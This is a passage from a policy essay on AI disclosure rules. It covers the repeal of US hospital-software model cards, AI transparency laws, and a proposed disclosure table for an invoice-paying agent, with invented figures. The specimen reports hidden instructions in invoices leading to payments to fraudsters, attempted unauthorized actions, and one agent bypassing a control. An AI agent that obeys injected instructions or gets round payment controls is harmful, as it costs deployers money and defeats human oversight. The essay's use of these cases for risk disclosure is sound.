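HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that HTI-1 required software to let a limited group of users write or revise attributes. A hospital could therefore have added its own test results beside the developer's and compared the two. The software also had to export users' feedback on a tool in a machine-readable form, with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. Developers had to manage the risks of their tools and publish information about how they did so.

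Developers had to comply from December 31, 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

### Why the agency changed its mind

On December 22, 2025, less than a year later, HHS (2025) announced a proposal to remove the requirement. The proposed rule, HTI-5, was mainly deregulatory. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC's summary of the proposal, says the agency wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements.

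ONC had four reasons for the proposal, which the California Department of Justice sets out in its objection. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that the benefits it had predicted in HTI-1 hadn't appeared. Developers of certified software also complained that other technology companies could sell similar tools without the same oversight. Finally, ONC expected a lighter burden to encourage innovation.

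In giving its first reason, ONC wrote that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also knew of no published research showing that the attributes had helped health organizations evaluate AI or use it better.

ONC had much better evidence on other parts of the programme. Its proposal in the Federal Register cited developers' test reports for 2024 to show that clinicians widely used a function for combining patients' records from different providers. Customers of Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, had used the function to reconcile 66 million medications, seven million allergies and 40 million health problems. ONC gave no such count for source attributes, so its claim is about an absence of evidence. Developers could presumably have counted how often users opened the attributes,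 since they counted use of the other function.

### The objections

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's objection on February 27, 2026. His office had been investigating hospitals' use of algorithms since August 2022. Many hospitals told his investigators that they relied on vendors' assessments that the tools were ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built the tools, and said that vendors often treated important information as proprietary.

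The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. The coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. The survey is decent evidence that hospitals want the information, but it doesn't directly answer ONC, because people often say they value disclosures they never open. The investigation also began before HTI-1, so hospitals' complaints show why someone might want a model card but not whether the cards helped.

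Bonta's best example of harm is an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that it was much less likely to select Black patients than white patients who were equally sick. The developer had used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. A card that plainly stated that the algorithm predicted cost might have alerted a hospital to the problem, but only if the reader understood why cost was a poor measure of need.

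Hospitals also have a legal reason to want the attributes. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex or age. Bonta argues that this becomes much harder if developers don't have to disclose those factors. He accepts that some hospitals find model cards difficult to use, but thinks the agency should have improved the cards.

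The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes one such improvement. Developers would publish the same attributes in a machine-readable form, with version numbers, through a standard software interface. A hospital's governance committee, an insurer or an accreditation body could then check them continuously. A committee responsible for dozens of tools could see what had changed without opening each card, though this would do less to improve the quality of the figures.

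### What the final rule did

*ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. ONC published it in the Federal Register two days later. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), the text of the rule, makes most of it effective 60 days after publication. Nonalgorithmic gives December 28 as the date the model card requirements end. The requirements are therefore still in force in early December, and will end three days before their second anniversary.

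The agency removed 14 criteria instead of the planned 34, revised seven and left 39 unchanged, but it still dropped the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule no longer requires developers to display source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, or regularly review and update their risk practices and attributes.

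HHS estimates the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, a figure that doesn't separate out what the model cards cost developers. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software companies, was still studying the rule but welcomed several of the changes.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the model cards wanted to keep them. Some told ONC that it was focusing on the wrong readers, because hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams needed the cards more than clinicians did. ONC accepted that transparency had value but still held that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the burden discouraged investment. It added that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

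Neither the FDA's review of medical devices nor the discrimination rule is a full replacement. The FDA's review doesn't cover many of the tools, and the discrimination rule puts its duty on the hospital. The hospital still has to investigate its tools, but it has lost its easiest way to get the facts from the developer.

A hospital can still ask for the 31 attributes in a contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write them into purchase agreements and to require them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a rural hospital with one IT manager may have to accept the standard contract.

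### Did the form fail?

The episode gives some support to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that mandated disclosure regularly fails. ONC wrote a long, detailed list, developers spent money on it, and two years later nobody could point to a decision it had improved. The list was put in front of people who were busy treating patients. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert needs to know whether to act on it, and she is unlikely to stop and read about the training data.

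But how often clinicians read the cards is a poor test of whether hospitals used them. Suppose a hospital has 40 predictive tools and a committee of five people who each read every card once a year, for a total of 200 readings. If 1,000 clinicians each see ten alerts a shift and work 200 shifts a year, they see two million alerts, or 10,000 for every reading of a card. The cards would look almost unused, even though the committee had reviewed every tool.

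The agency also allowed very little time for evidence to appear, announcing its proposal 356 days after developers had to comply. Hospitals often sign software contracts for several years, so many wouldn't have chosen a new records system or predictive tool in that time. Researchers would have needed to collect and analyse data on purchases before and after the rule, then publish the results. The Chilean food study used purchases from two and a half years after the warnings began.

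The main failure was therefore probably the lack of measurement. ONC could have asked developers to report how often each kind of user opened the attributes, and asked a sample of hospitals whether they had ever rejected a tool, changed a setting or asked the vendor a question because of a card. It could also have introduced the rule at different times for different developers, which would have allowed a comparison like those in the fracking studies. Without such evidence, neither supporters nor opponents could show whether the cards had worked.

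The original design may still have been flawed. A purchasing committee needs the attributes before it buys, but HTI-1 put them inside software that the hospital already had. A clinician may need only one line, such as a warning that the tool performs poorly in children. If ONC had written separate disclosures for these two readers, fewer attributes might have gone unread.

The developers' complaint about unequal treatment also deserves more sympathy than Bonta gives it. He replies that certification is voluntary and brings a commercial advantage, and that ONC shouldn't lower its standards to match the least regulated companies. But a hospital comparing a certified vendor's sepsis tool with one from an uncertified start-up would have had 31 attributes for the first and possibly none for the second. Agents would raise the same problem if a rule covered accounting software but not a general-purpose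 agent that a company uses for its accounts.

Documents written before a tool is in use also can't include some useful facts. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Because someone kept count, Medicare learned that clinicians had approved more than half of the requests the AI didn't.

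### What AI laws require developers to hand over

Several newer laws require AI developers to document their products, but they differ in who gets the information.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Main content | Format and updates | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight, logs | Instructions for use, with no fixed template; must cover maintenance and planned changes | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
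| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own systems | The model's capabilities, limits and technical requirements | Minimum list of items; must stay up to date | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | The public | Intended uses and restrictions; from the largest developers, also assessments of catastrophic risk | Web page; new report for each new or substantially changed model | Up to $1 million per violation |
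| New York RAISE Act | The public and a state office | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Deployers of tools for important decisions about people | Intended uses, training data, limitations, instructions | No fixed template; notice of material updates | Civil penalties under consumer protection law |
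| US federal purchasing guidance | Agencies that buy language models | Use policy, model or system card, user guidance | Set by contract | Loss of the contract |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to what the finance manager needs. A developer of a high-risk system must give deployers "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions. These must include the accuracy the developer found in testing, the circumstances that could reduce it, and what the developer knows about robustness and cybersecurity. They must also explain how people can oversee the system and how to collect and read its logs. The instructions would therefore answer, at least in part, five of her six questions, but not how the three contracts divide responsibility.

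But the duty doesn't cover her invoice agent. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has one of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Paying suppliers isn't on the list. If her company used the same agent to rank job applicants, the rules for high-risk systems would probably apply. The company might then become the system's legal provider, because it had changed the agent's purpose.

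EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties for high-risk systems. The start date would move from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even after the duties take effect, Article 13 lets developers choose which accuracy measures to report, so the instructions for two systems may be as hard to compare as two FactSheets. Technical standards could limit that choice.

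Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required developers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own products. The European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply since August 2, 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The developer of an invoice agent could use this documentation to learn what formats the model accepts and what its licence allows. But the Act's minimum list of contents does not include safety test results, and nothing obliges the agent developer to pass on the documentation it receives.

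California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is meant to limit catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A $10,000 loss from a forged invoice is far below that threshold. The law covers developers of the most powerful models, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. What they publish describes the model, so a company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually has nothing to publish.

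New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law closely but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Both laws penalize developers that don't publish the required information, and they may make the models that agents run on safer, but neither was meant to help a company choose a product such as accounting software.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation of how the developers had evaluated the systems and how deployers should monitor them. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version, which starts on January 1, 2027, is narrower but still requires developers to give deployers documentation and tell them about material updates. The duty to report updates resembles the one for safety data sheets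 and would be valuable for agents too. But the law covers decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and lending, so again it doesn't apply to supplier payments.

The US government also asks for documentation when it buys AI. In December 2025, the White House told agencies buying large language models to obtain a model or system card, an acceptable use policy and guidance for users, with the aim of keeping what it calls ideological bias out of federal AI. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, which also describes exceptions for free open-source licences and for contractors' incidental use. Eleven days after the guidance came out, the same administration's HHS proposed to stop requiring model cards in hospital software.

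A private company has no right to see what a vendor gives an agency. But a vendor that has written a card for the government might share it with other customers at little extra cost. The card would probably still lack the invoice agent's payment limits and error rate, since the guidance covers the language model and its answers.

Regulators can also focus on deployers, as UK regulators did in an October 2026 joint statement that addressed deployers' responsibility for AI agents. This responsibility gives a company good reason to question its supplier, but doesn't oblige the supplier to answer. The finance manager can already get only what the developer chooses to publish or agrees to put in the contract, and US hospitals will be in the same position after December 28.

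## What a disclosure for deployers should contain and how to standardize it

The finance manager chooses an invoice agent, sets its permissions, assigns people to check its work, and decides after each update whether to keep using it. A disclosure for deployers should include any fact that could change one of these decisions. For example, it should include the agent's error rate, because she needs it to decide which payments a person should check.

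Suppose the agent sometimes pays the wrong amount or the wrong supplier, and the company loses the full payment when it does. Checking a payment is worthwhile only if

*q × d × L > c*

where *q* is the agent's error rate, *d* is the share of mistakes the checker catches, *L* is the size of the payment and *c* is the cost of the check. If a check takes two minutes of someone's time, it costs about $2. With an error rate of 0.2% and a perfect checker, it makes sense to check payments above $1,000. If the error rate is 0.4%, the limit should be $500. If the rate is 0.2% but the checker catches only half the mistakes, it should be $2,000. A finance manager who doesn't know the error rate has to guess where to set the limit.

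### A summary, a table and the evidence

A disclosure could have three layers: a one-page summary, a table with fixed rows, and links to the evidence. This design combines findings from other fields, and nobody seems to have tested it on companies that buy agents.

A summary is useful because a ten-minute document is worth opening even if it is unlikely to change the reader's mind, and because the laboratory experiments on complexity showed that people with bad news tend to hide it in long reports. But a short document can still fail, as the mutual-fund summary did when investors didn't understand what a fee meant for them. The summary should therefore state consequences, such as "about four wrong payments in 2,000 invoices", instead of "99.8% accuracy".

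Most of the evidence for a fixed table comes from disclosures that don't use one. Model cards use dozens of names for the same topic, and more than half of the vendors who filled in the city governments' open-ended form gave no performance results. A fixed row also makes a gap visible. In the experiments on silence, people were too trusting when a number was missing, so a developer that hasn't run a test should have to write "not tested" in that row. Since professional investors often missed changes in companies' annual reports, the table should show the old value beside any new one.

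The third layer would hold test methods, full results and sample logs for security staff, insurers, auditors and software. Few people would open it. The list of attributes in US hospital software had to serve every reader at once. Separate layers would let a developer publish 200 pages for specialists without making the finance manager read them.

### A specimen for one invoice agent

The product, the tests and all the figures in this specimen are invented. The summary might read:

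> Example Invoice Agent 4.2 can pay existing suppliers up to $1,000 without approval. Someone at your company must approve larger payments. In our own tests, before any human check, the agent got about four payments wrong in every 2,000 invoices, and it did worse on handwritten ones. Instructions hidden in an invoice caused a payment to a fraudster in 4 of 500 tests. You can stop the agent at any time, but you can't cancel a payment after 5 p.m. on the day it is made. These figures may not hold after March 31, 2027, or after a change to the model, the tools or the payment limits.

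The table would give the details.

| Field | Invented entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version and configuration | Agent 4.2 with model M-7 and standard settings; one full test in September 2026, on 3,000 past invoices from 40 US companies | Developer's records |
| Tools and permissions | Reads one mailbox and the supplier list; creates and sends payments. Cannot add suppliers or change bank details | Software settings |
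| Actions without approval | Payments to existing suppliers up to $1,000 each ($500 in version 4.1) and $10,000 a day; the payment system enforces both limits | Software settings |
| Stopping, undoing and logs | Staff can stop one task or the whole agent, and can cancel a payment until 5 p.m. the same day. Logs show every document read and action taken, and last 12 months | Developer's test |
| Errors | Wrong payee or amount on 6 of 3,000 invoices (0.2%), worth $7,200 in total: 3 of 2,850 typed invoices and 3 of 150 handwritten ones | Developer's test |
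| Unauthorized actions | Attempted on 4 of 3,000 invoices; completed on none (true rate could be as high as 0.1%) | Developer's test |
| Hostile instructions | Agent followed 15 of 500 hidden instructions; money left the test account in 4 cases | Developer's test |
| Incidents | January to September 2026, 400,000 invoices at 60 customers: 300 wrong payments, 2 payments to fraudsters, 1 case of the agent bypassing a control | Customers' reports |
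| Duties left to the deployer | Approve payments above the limit; confirm new bank details by phone; give the agent its own login | Contract |
| Invalidation triggers | New model, new tool, higher payment limit, or March 31, 2027, whichever comes first | Developer's commitment |

The last column adapts an idea from the Agent Reliability Profile, a proposed standard document for agents in banks and other financial firms. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose labeling each important entry as measured, checked against the software's settings, taken from a signed document, vouched for by a named person, or absent. A reader could then see, for example, that a developer had measured its error rate but had only promised to keep logs. The entries would still need to be verified.

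Hsu and colleagues also offer a vocabulary for the row on permissions. They sort an agent's actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard each action is to undo. Drafting a document is fully reversible, writing a note in an internal system is reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. Two vendors that both advertise "payment processing" would have to disclose whether their agents draft payments or send them. Hsu and colleagues would also require a list of prohibited actions, since a reader can't safely assume that an agent is unable to do something the disclosure doesn't mention.

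Errors and unauthorized actions need separate rows because they call for different responses. A person who checks payments may catch an amount the agent misread during a permitted task, but only the software's limits may stop an agent that tries to change a supplier's bank details without permission. Counting attempts as well as completed actions helps customers who plan to loosen those limits. Four blocked attempts in 3,000 invoices did no damage, but similar attempts might succeed under looser limits.

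For hostile instructions, the most important figure is how often money left the account, not how often the agent noticed an attack. The specimen gives no upper limit for the attack rate because the 500 attacks aren't a random sample of what fraudsters will try, and a fraudster who finds one instruction that works will use it again.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed. The definition suits the guidance's purpose, which is mainly to help organizations that train and evaluate powerful agents. But a developer that used it alone would leave out every payment caused by a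 forged invoice, and probably ordinary misreadings too, so the specimen has three counts.

Error rates from testing and from customer reports are more informative together than alone. The specimen's customers reported wrong payments on 0.075% of invoices, well below the 0.2% in testing. The agent might do better in practice, or people might have caught many mistakes before the money left. Some customers may also have missed mistakes or not reported them.

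### Whether approval means anything

How much control people gain from having to approve larger payments depends on how carefully they review them. Someone who approves 200 payments in ten minutes spends an average of three seconds on each. Hsu and colleagues would therefore check approval logs for how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes, rather than accept the approval setting as proof that a person is in control. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would count the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

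They also describe a direct test in which the company occasionally inserts a harmless but incorrect proposal, sees whether the reviewer catches it, and blocks it before it takes effect. The share that reviewers catch is the *d* in the formula above. Only the deployer can measure *d* for its own staff, but a developer could disclose how many approvals a typical customer has to handle in a day. A company with one part-time bookkeeper may not be able to do the checking that the agent's safety depends on.

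### Why "no failures" needs a denominator

A developer could truthfully write that its agent made no wrong payments in testing after testing it on ten invoices. Even 300 tests leave a lot of room for bad luck. If an agent has a true failure rate *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

An agent that fails on 1% of invoices has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If an agent does pass all 300, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is therefore about 1%, and a company that processes 2,000 invoices could still have 20 failures. When there are no failures in testing, dividing three by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this limit.

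| Tests with no failures | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in 2,000 invoices at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The agent may be much better than the upper limit suggests, but the test can't show it. The shortcut works only if the tests are independent and representative of the invoices the agent will handle. A developer that runs the same 30 invoices ten times each has 300 results but has learned about only 30 invoices.

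The same reasoning helps with results that include failures. Six failures in 3,000 invoices give a rate of 0.2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.4%. Using the upper limit instead of the rate in the earlier example would halve the amount above which a payment is worth checking. The developer can print the upper limit beside the rate so that the finance manager doesn't have to calculate it.

### Why a result may not carry over

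A large test can still mislead if its invoices differ from the buyer's. In the specimen, 5% of the test invoices were handwritten, and the agent failed on 2% of those but on only about 0.1% of the typed ones. Suppose 40% of the invoices the finance manager's company receives are handwritten ones from small builders. Of every 2,000 invoices, 800 would be handwritten, and the agent would get about 16 of those and one of the typed ones wrong. The company would make about 17 wrong payments, whereas the overall failure rate of 0.2% would have led her to expect four.

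She can make this calculation only because the developer reported the two kinds of invoice separately. Three failures in 150 is still limited evidence, and the true failure rate for handwritten invoices could be above 5%. The breakdown at least shows her which invoices to try in a pilot.

The gap between test results and real performance is likely to be wider when the tasks differ. A buyer can learn little from a high score on a customer service or coding test about how often an agent will pay a duplicate invoice. The tools, permissions and consequences of a mistake all differ, and a person may be present in only one of the two settings. Hsu and colleagues propose that each result come with a statement of how closely the test matched real use, covering the data, tools, permissions, response times and known differences. A buyer can't use this statement to work out how much worse the agent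 will do in her company, but it will help her judge whether a result is relevant.

### Measuring reliability as well as accuracy

An average error rate also leaves out how an agent fails. Suppose two agents each get 2% of invoices wrong, but one fails on the same badly scanned invoices every time, while the other fails on different invoices each time it runs. The company could avoid most of the first agent's mistakes by sending bad scans to a person, but it has no similar way to avoid the second agent's mistakes.

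A developer has to run the same task several times to tell these agents apart. Hsu and colleagues list measures for this purpose, which they credit to earlier work by Rabanser and colleagues. The measures include success across repeated runs, consistency on equivalent inputs, and robustness to small changes, such as a new invoice layout. They also cover whether the agent follows its rules, whether it detects tasks outside its remit, and whether its stated confidence is accurate. If an agent reports 90% confidence on each of 100 invoices, it should be right on about 90 of them. Hsu and colleagues also want reports on how severe the errors are and how long the agent takes to return to a safe state.

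They keep these results separate because a single score could hide a serious weakness. They would set minimum results, called floors, before testing begins. An agent that failed a safety floor wouldn't get a profile, however well it did on average. For an invoice agent, one floor might be that it never completes a payment to an account that isn't on the supplier list.

Hsu and colleagues call these measures fairly standard, but list several open questions about how to use them, including how many times to repeat a test and which measures best predict real incidents. The question about prediction matters most to a buyer. Until someone has compared test results with what later happened at customers' companies, a consistency score is only a reasonable clue about an agent's safety.

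### What existing schemas cover

A schema is a fixed list of fields, with rules on what each can contain. JSON is a common machine-readable format that gives each value a label. A developer might publish the label "maximum payment without approval" with the value 1,000 and the unit "US dollars". If the value rises to 5,000 in the next version, the customer's software can alert the finance manager without interpreting a paragraph.

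Four existing schemas or proposals contain parts of what a deployer needs.

| Schema | What it describes | Test results | Expiry | Main gap for a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | An agent's skills and how to reach it | No field | Version number only | No safety information |
| Policy Card | Rules for one deployment | Thresholds, not results | Start and end dates | No evidence of how well the agent performs |
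| Agent Reliability Profile | One deployment in a financial firm | Yes, if someone has tested it | End date and list of triggers | Exists only after a firm has configured the agent |
| Atlas core fields | An AI model | Named benchmarks | Not specified | No tools, permissions or approvals |

The A2A card includes an optional field for the web address of the agent's documentation, according to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues. A developer could put the address of its safety disclosure there, and any software that found the agent would find the disclosure too. This would take almost no effort and wouldn't require a change to the protocol.

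*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a ten-section file of instructions for an agent and its controls. Each rule names who is acting, the action, what it affects, the condition and the effect, which can only be to allow the action, deny it or require escalation. For example, a company could require a person to decide when the invoice agent tries to pay a supplier more than $1,000. The card also sets thresholds that trigger an automatic failure. An accompanying program checks that the file is complete and that its end date doesn't fall before its start date. It can confirm that a rule exists in the right form, but not that the agent obeys it. The most useful part for a buyer is the exact wording of rules, which a developer could copy into its row on approvals.

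The Agent Reliability Profile is the closest match. Hsu and colleagues, one of whom is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, published it in September 2026 as a working draft for comment. Each profile specifies the setting, actions, degree of autonomy and controls for which an agent is claimed to work reliably. In their example, a bank's agent for handling payment problems may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but may not move money or contact customers. When the vendor releases a new model, the profile is suspended until the bank retests the agent.

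But a profile describes what a bank has already set up. Hsu and colleagues argue that a vendor can document what its product can do, while the customer's settings determine what the agent can reach. They are right, so the finance manager can't read a profile of her own agent before she buys it. She needs the developer's disclosure for a typical configuration, which she could later adapt into her own profile. A large bank has staff to do that, but a 300-person company may have to rely on the developer's table and a short pilot.

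Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 core fields for powerful models, published both as JSON and as documents for people to read. The fields would be too general for an invoice agent, but the reasoning behind them applies to agents too. Mamirov and colleagues reject a new framework because developers already face too many. They also reject an immediate worldwide standard because governments differ and might settle for the weakest version they can all accept. A small shared core added to existing documents seems more achievable.

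These schemas are largely compatible. The developer's table could use the Agent Reliability Profile's action classes and invalidation triggers and follow the format of a Policy Card's rules, and the A2A card could list the table's address. The prototype card in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* is as untested as the others.

### Where NIST's work stands

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the most obvious body to bring these pieces together. In February 2026, it launched an initiative to support industry-led standards for agents, encourage open protocols, and research agents' identity and security (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The research includes security evaluations meant partly to help consumers compare products, which is close to what the finance manager needs. NIST's guidelines will be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury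 (2026) expects the initiative may lead to guidance that influences purchasing requirements and vendor checks.

According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position among companies that responded to NIST's request for comments was that NIST should add guidance on agents to its existing frameworks rather than create a new system. Amazon and Microsoft took this view. NIST's proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents would do roughly this. Such controls help an organization secure an agent, but they don't require a developer to disclose anything to its customers.

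Much of the rest is recent and unfinished. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series of NIST blog posts on how to establish which agent is acting and what it has permission to do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for AI.) It lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work, so the row on duties has no official template yet. On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft set of terms for attacks on agents, with comments open until December 18, so the vocabulary for the row on hostile instructions is also provisional.

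As of early December, NIST doesn't seem to have published a disclosure format for buyers of agents. A regulator that wanted one soon would have to write it or adapt a proposal such as the Agent Reliability Profile.

### Are the metrics too immature?

The lack of agreed measures is a serious objection to requiring disclosure of a standard failure rate for agents now. Weil and colleagues treat it as a reason to look for another tool. If a law mandated a poor test, developers would spend years improving their scores on it, and buyers might trust those scores too much.

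The objection is weaker for six of the specimen's ten rows, which need clear definitions but no performance test: configuration, permissions, actions without approval, stopping and logs, duties, and invalidation triggers. The finance manager could rule out an agent because it can change bank details without approval, even if nobody agrees on how to measure its accuracy. A developer already knows these facts and could disclose them with little effort.

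A regulator could therefore standardize the headings first and the metrics later. At first, developers would report the rates of errors and attacks in their own tests, along with the number of cases and a description of them. Buyers couldn't compare those rates reliably, but they could tell a test on 3,000 invoices from one on 30. A standards body could then develop common tests for tasks that many companies share, starting with well-defined ones such as paying invoices.

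Each required metric should have an expiry date, perhaps two years after its introduction. The standards body would then have to renew or replace it, so an easy test wouldn't stay in the rules by default. But a new metric breaks the comparison with earlier years, as changes to the pollution inventory's reporting rules did, so developers could publish results on the old and new tests side by side for one release.

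The disclosures themselves also need expiry dates. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security rather than a one-time check. Both worked examples in the Agent Reliability Profile expire after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. A month may be sensible for a bank's agents, but a small company could have to reread 12 disclosures a year. A longer period would probably suit it better, with prompt notice of any material change and the old values shown beside the new ones.

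### Gaming and endless configurations

Developers will try to look good on any standard table. The specimen gives the total value of the wrong payments as well as their number, so fixing only the small mistakes doesn't look like a big improvement. A developer should also have to report every full test of the version it sells, so it can't publish only its best result. These measures don't prevent a developer from lying or from training its agent on invoices like those in the test. But vague disclosures are also easy to manipulate, and a buyer is less likely to notice.

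Avoiding a single pass mark also helps, because developers would do just enough to pass, as Chile's cereal makers did. A table of separate results gives developers less to gain from reaching any one threshold, but it takes longer to read than a badge.

Configurations are a harder problem because an agent with five settings and three options for each has 243 possible configurations, and no developer will test them all. A developer could test two or three common ones and list the settings that would make the results unreliable, as the specimen does with a higher payment limit. A customer who raises the limit to $5,000 then knows she is relying on her own judgement.

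For platforms on which customers build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues suggest that the platform's owner disclose a ceiling, meaning the most that any agent on the platform can do. For example, the owner might state that no agent can send a payment without a person's approval. The owner would have to enforce the ceiling in software. Because the claim covers every configuration, one counterexample would disprove it. HubSpot, for example, could publish a ceiling for Breeze. A ceiling limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't show whether the agent does its job well.

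### Testing the form on buyers before adopting it

Hsu and colleagues plan to begin by testing their vocabulary. Two institutions will describe the same agent, and their descriptions should match. This is a good way to check whether people fill in a form consistently. A separate test should check whether readers understand the completed form, since a consistent table could still confuse a finance manager.

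A regulator could recruit people who buy software for small and medium-sized companies and ask each to choose among three fictional invoice agents, one of which would clearly best suit the company described in the exercise. Half, chosen at random, would get documents like those vendors publish now, and the other half would get the summary and table, with links to the evidence. Both groups should be free to use their usual AI tools, since many buyers will do so in practice.

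The test would measure whether people can find a specific answer, such as the largest payment the agent can make on its own, whether they choose the right agent, and how long they take. The researchers should also ask how confident people are, because a form that made buyers more confident in wrong choices would be worse than a confusing one.

The exercise should include some traps. For example, one agent might have no failures in 30 tests and another two failures in 2,000. The first agent's failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, while the upper limit for the second is about 0.3%. If most participants choose the first agent, printing the number of tests isn't enough, and the summary needs to explain what it means. Another trap could be a disclosure that lapsed last month because the developer changed the model.

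The test needn't be large. If half of the participants choose correctly with today's documents and 70% do with the new form, a study with about 95 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller improvement would require many more people.

A form that succeeds in an exercise might not succeed in real purchases, as the French supermarket trial showed for food labels. A regulator could therefore introduce the form in stages after the exercise and record how customers use it, to gather the evidence ONC lacked for its model cards. Hsu and colleagues plan to stop if profiles cost too much to produce or don't help anyone make decisions, and the same rule would suit a disclosure form. If buyers find the payment limit faster but still choose the wrong agent, the designers should change the form before any developer has to fill it in.

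## How agent disclosures could be verified

A clear form helps only if its contents are true. In the specimen for the invoice agent, nearly all the test results came from the developer, so a finance manager could read the table correctly and still choose the wrong agent because of a false error rate. Someone other than the developer has to check at least some of the entries. Evidence from other fields suggests that who chooses and pays the checker matters a great deal.

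### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. For many of them, a private auditor measures the emissions and reports them to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. State rules limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors that cheated. Even so, the regulator thought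 the reports too unreliable to use.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories and changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditors reported.
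- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

To measure accuracy, they calculated for each pollutant

*score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings*

and averaged the scores. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

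Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to do this. Several firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from picking more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

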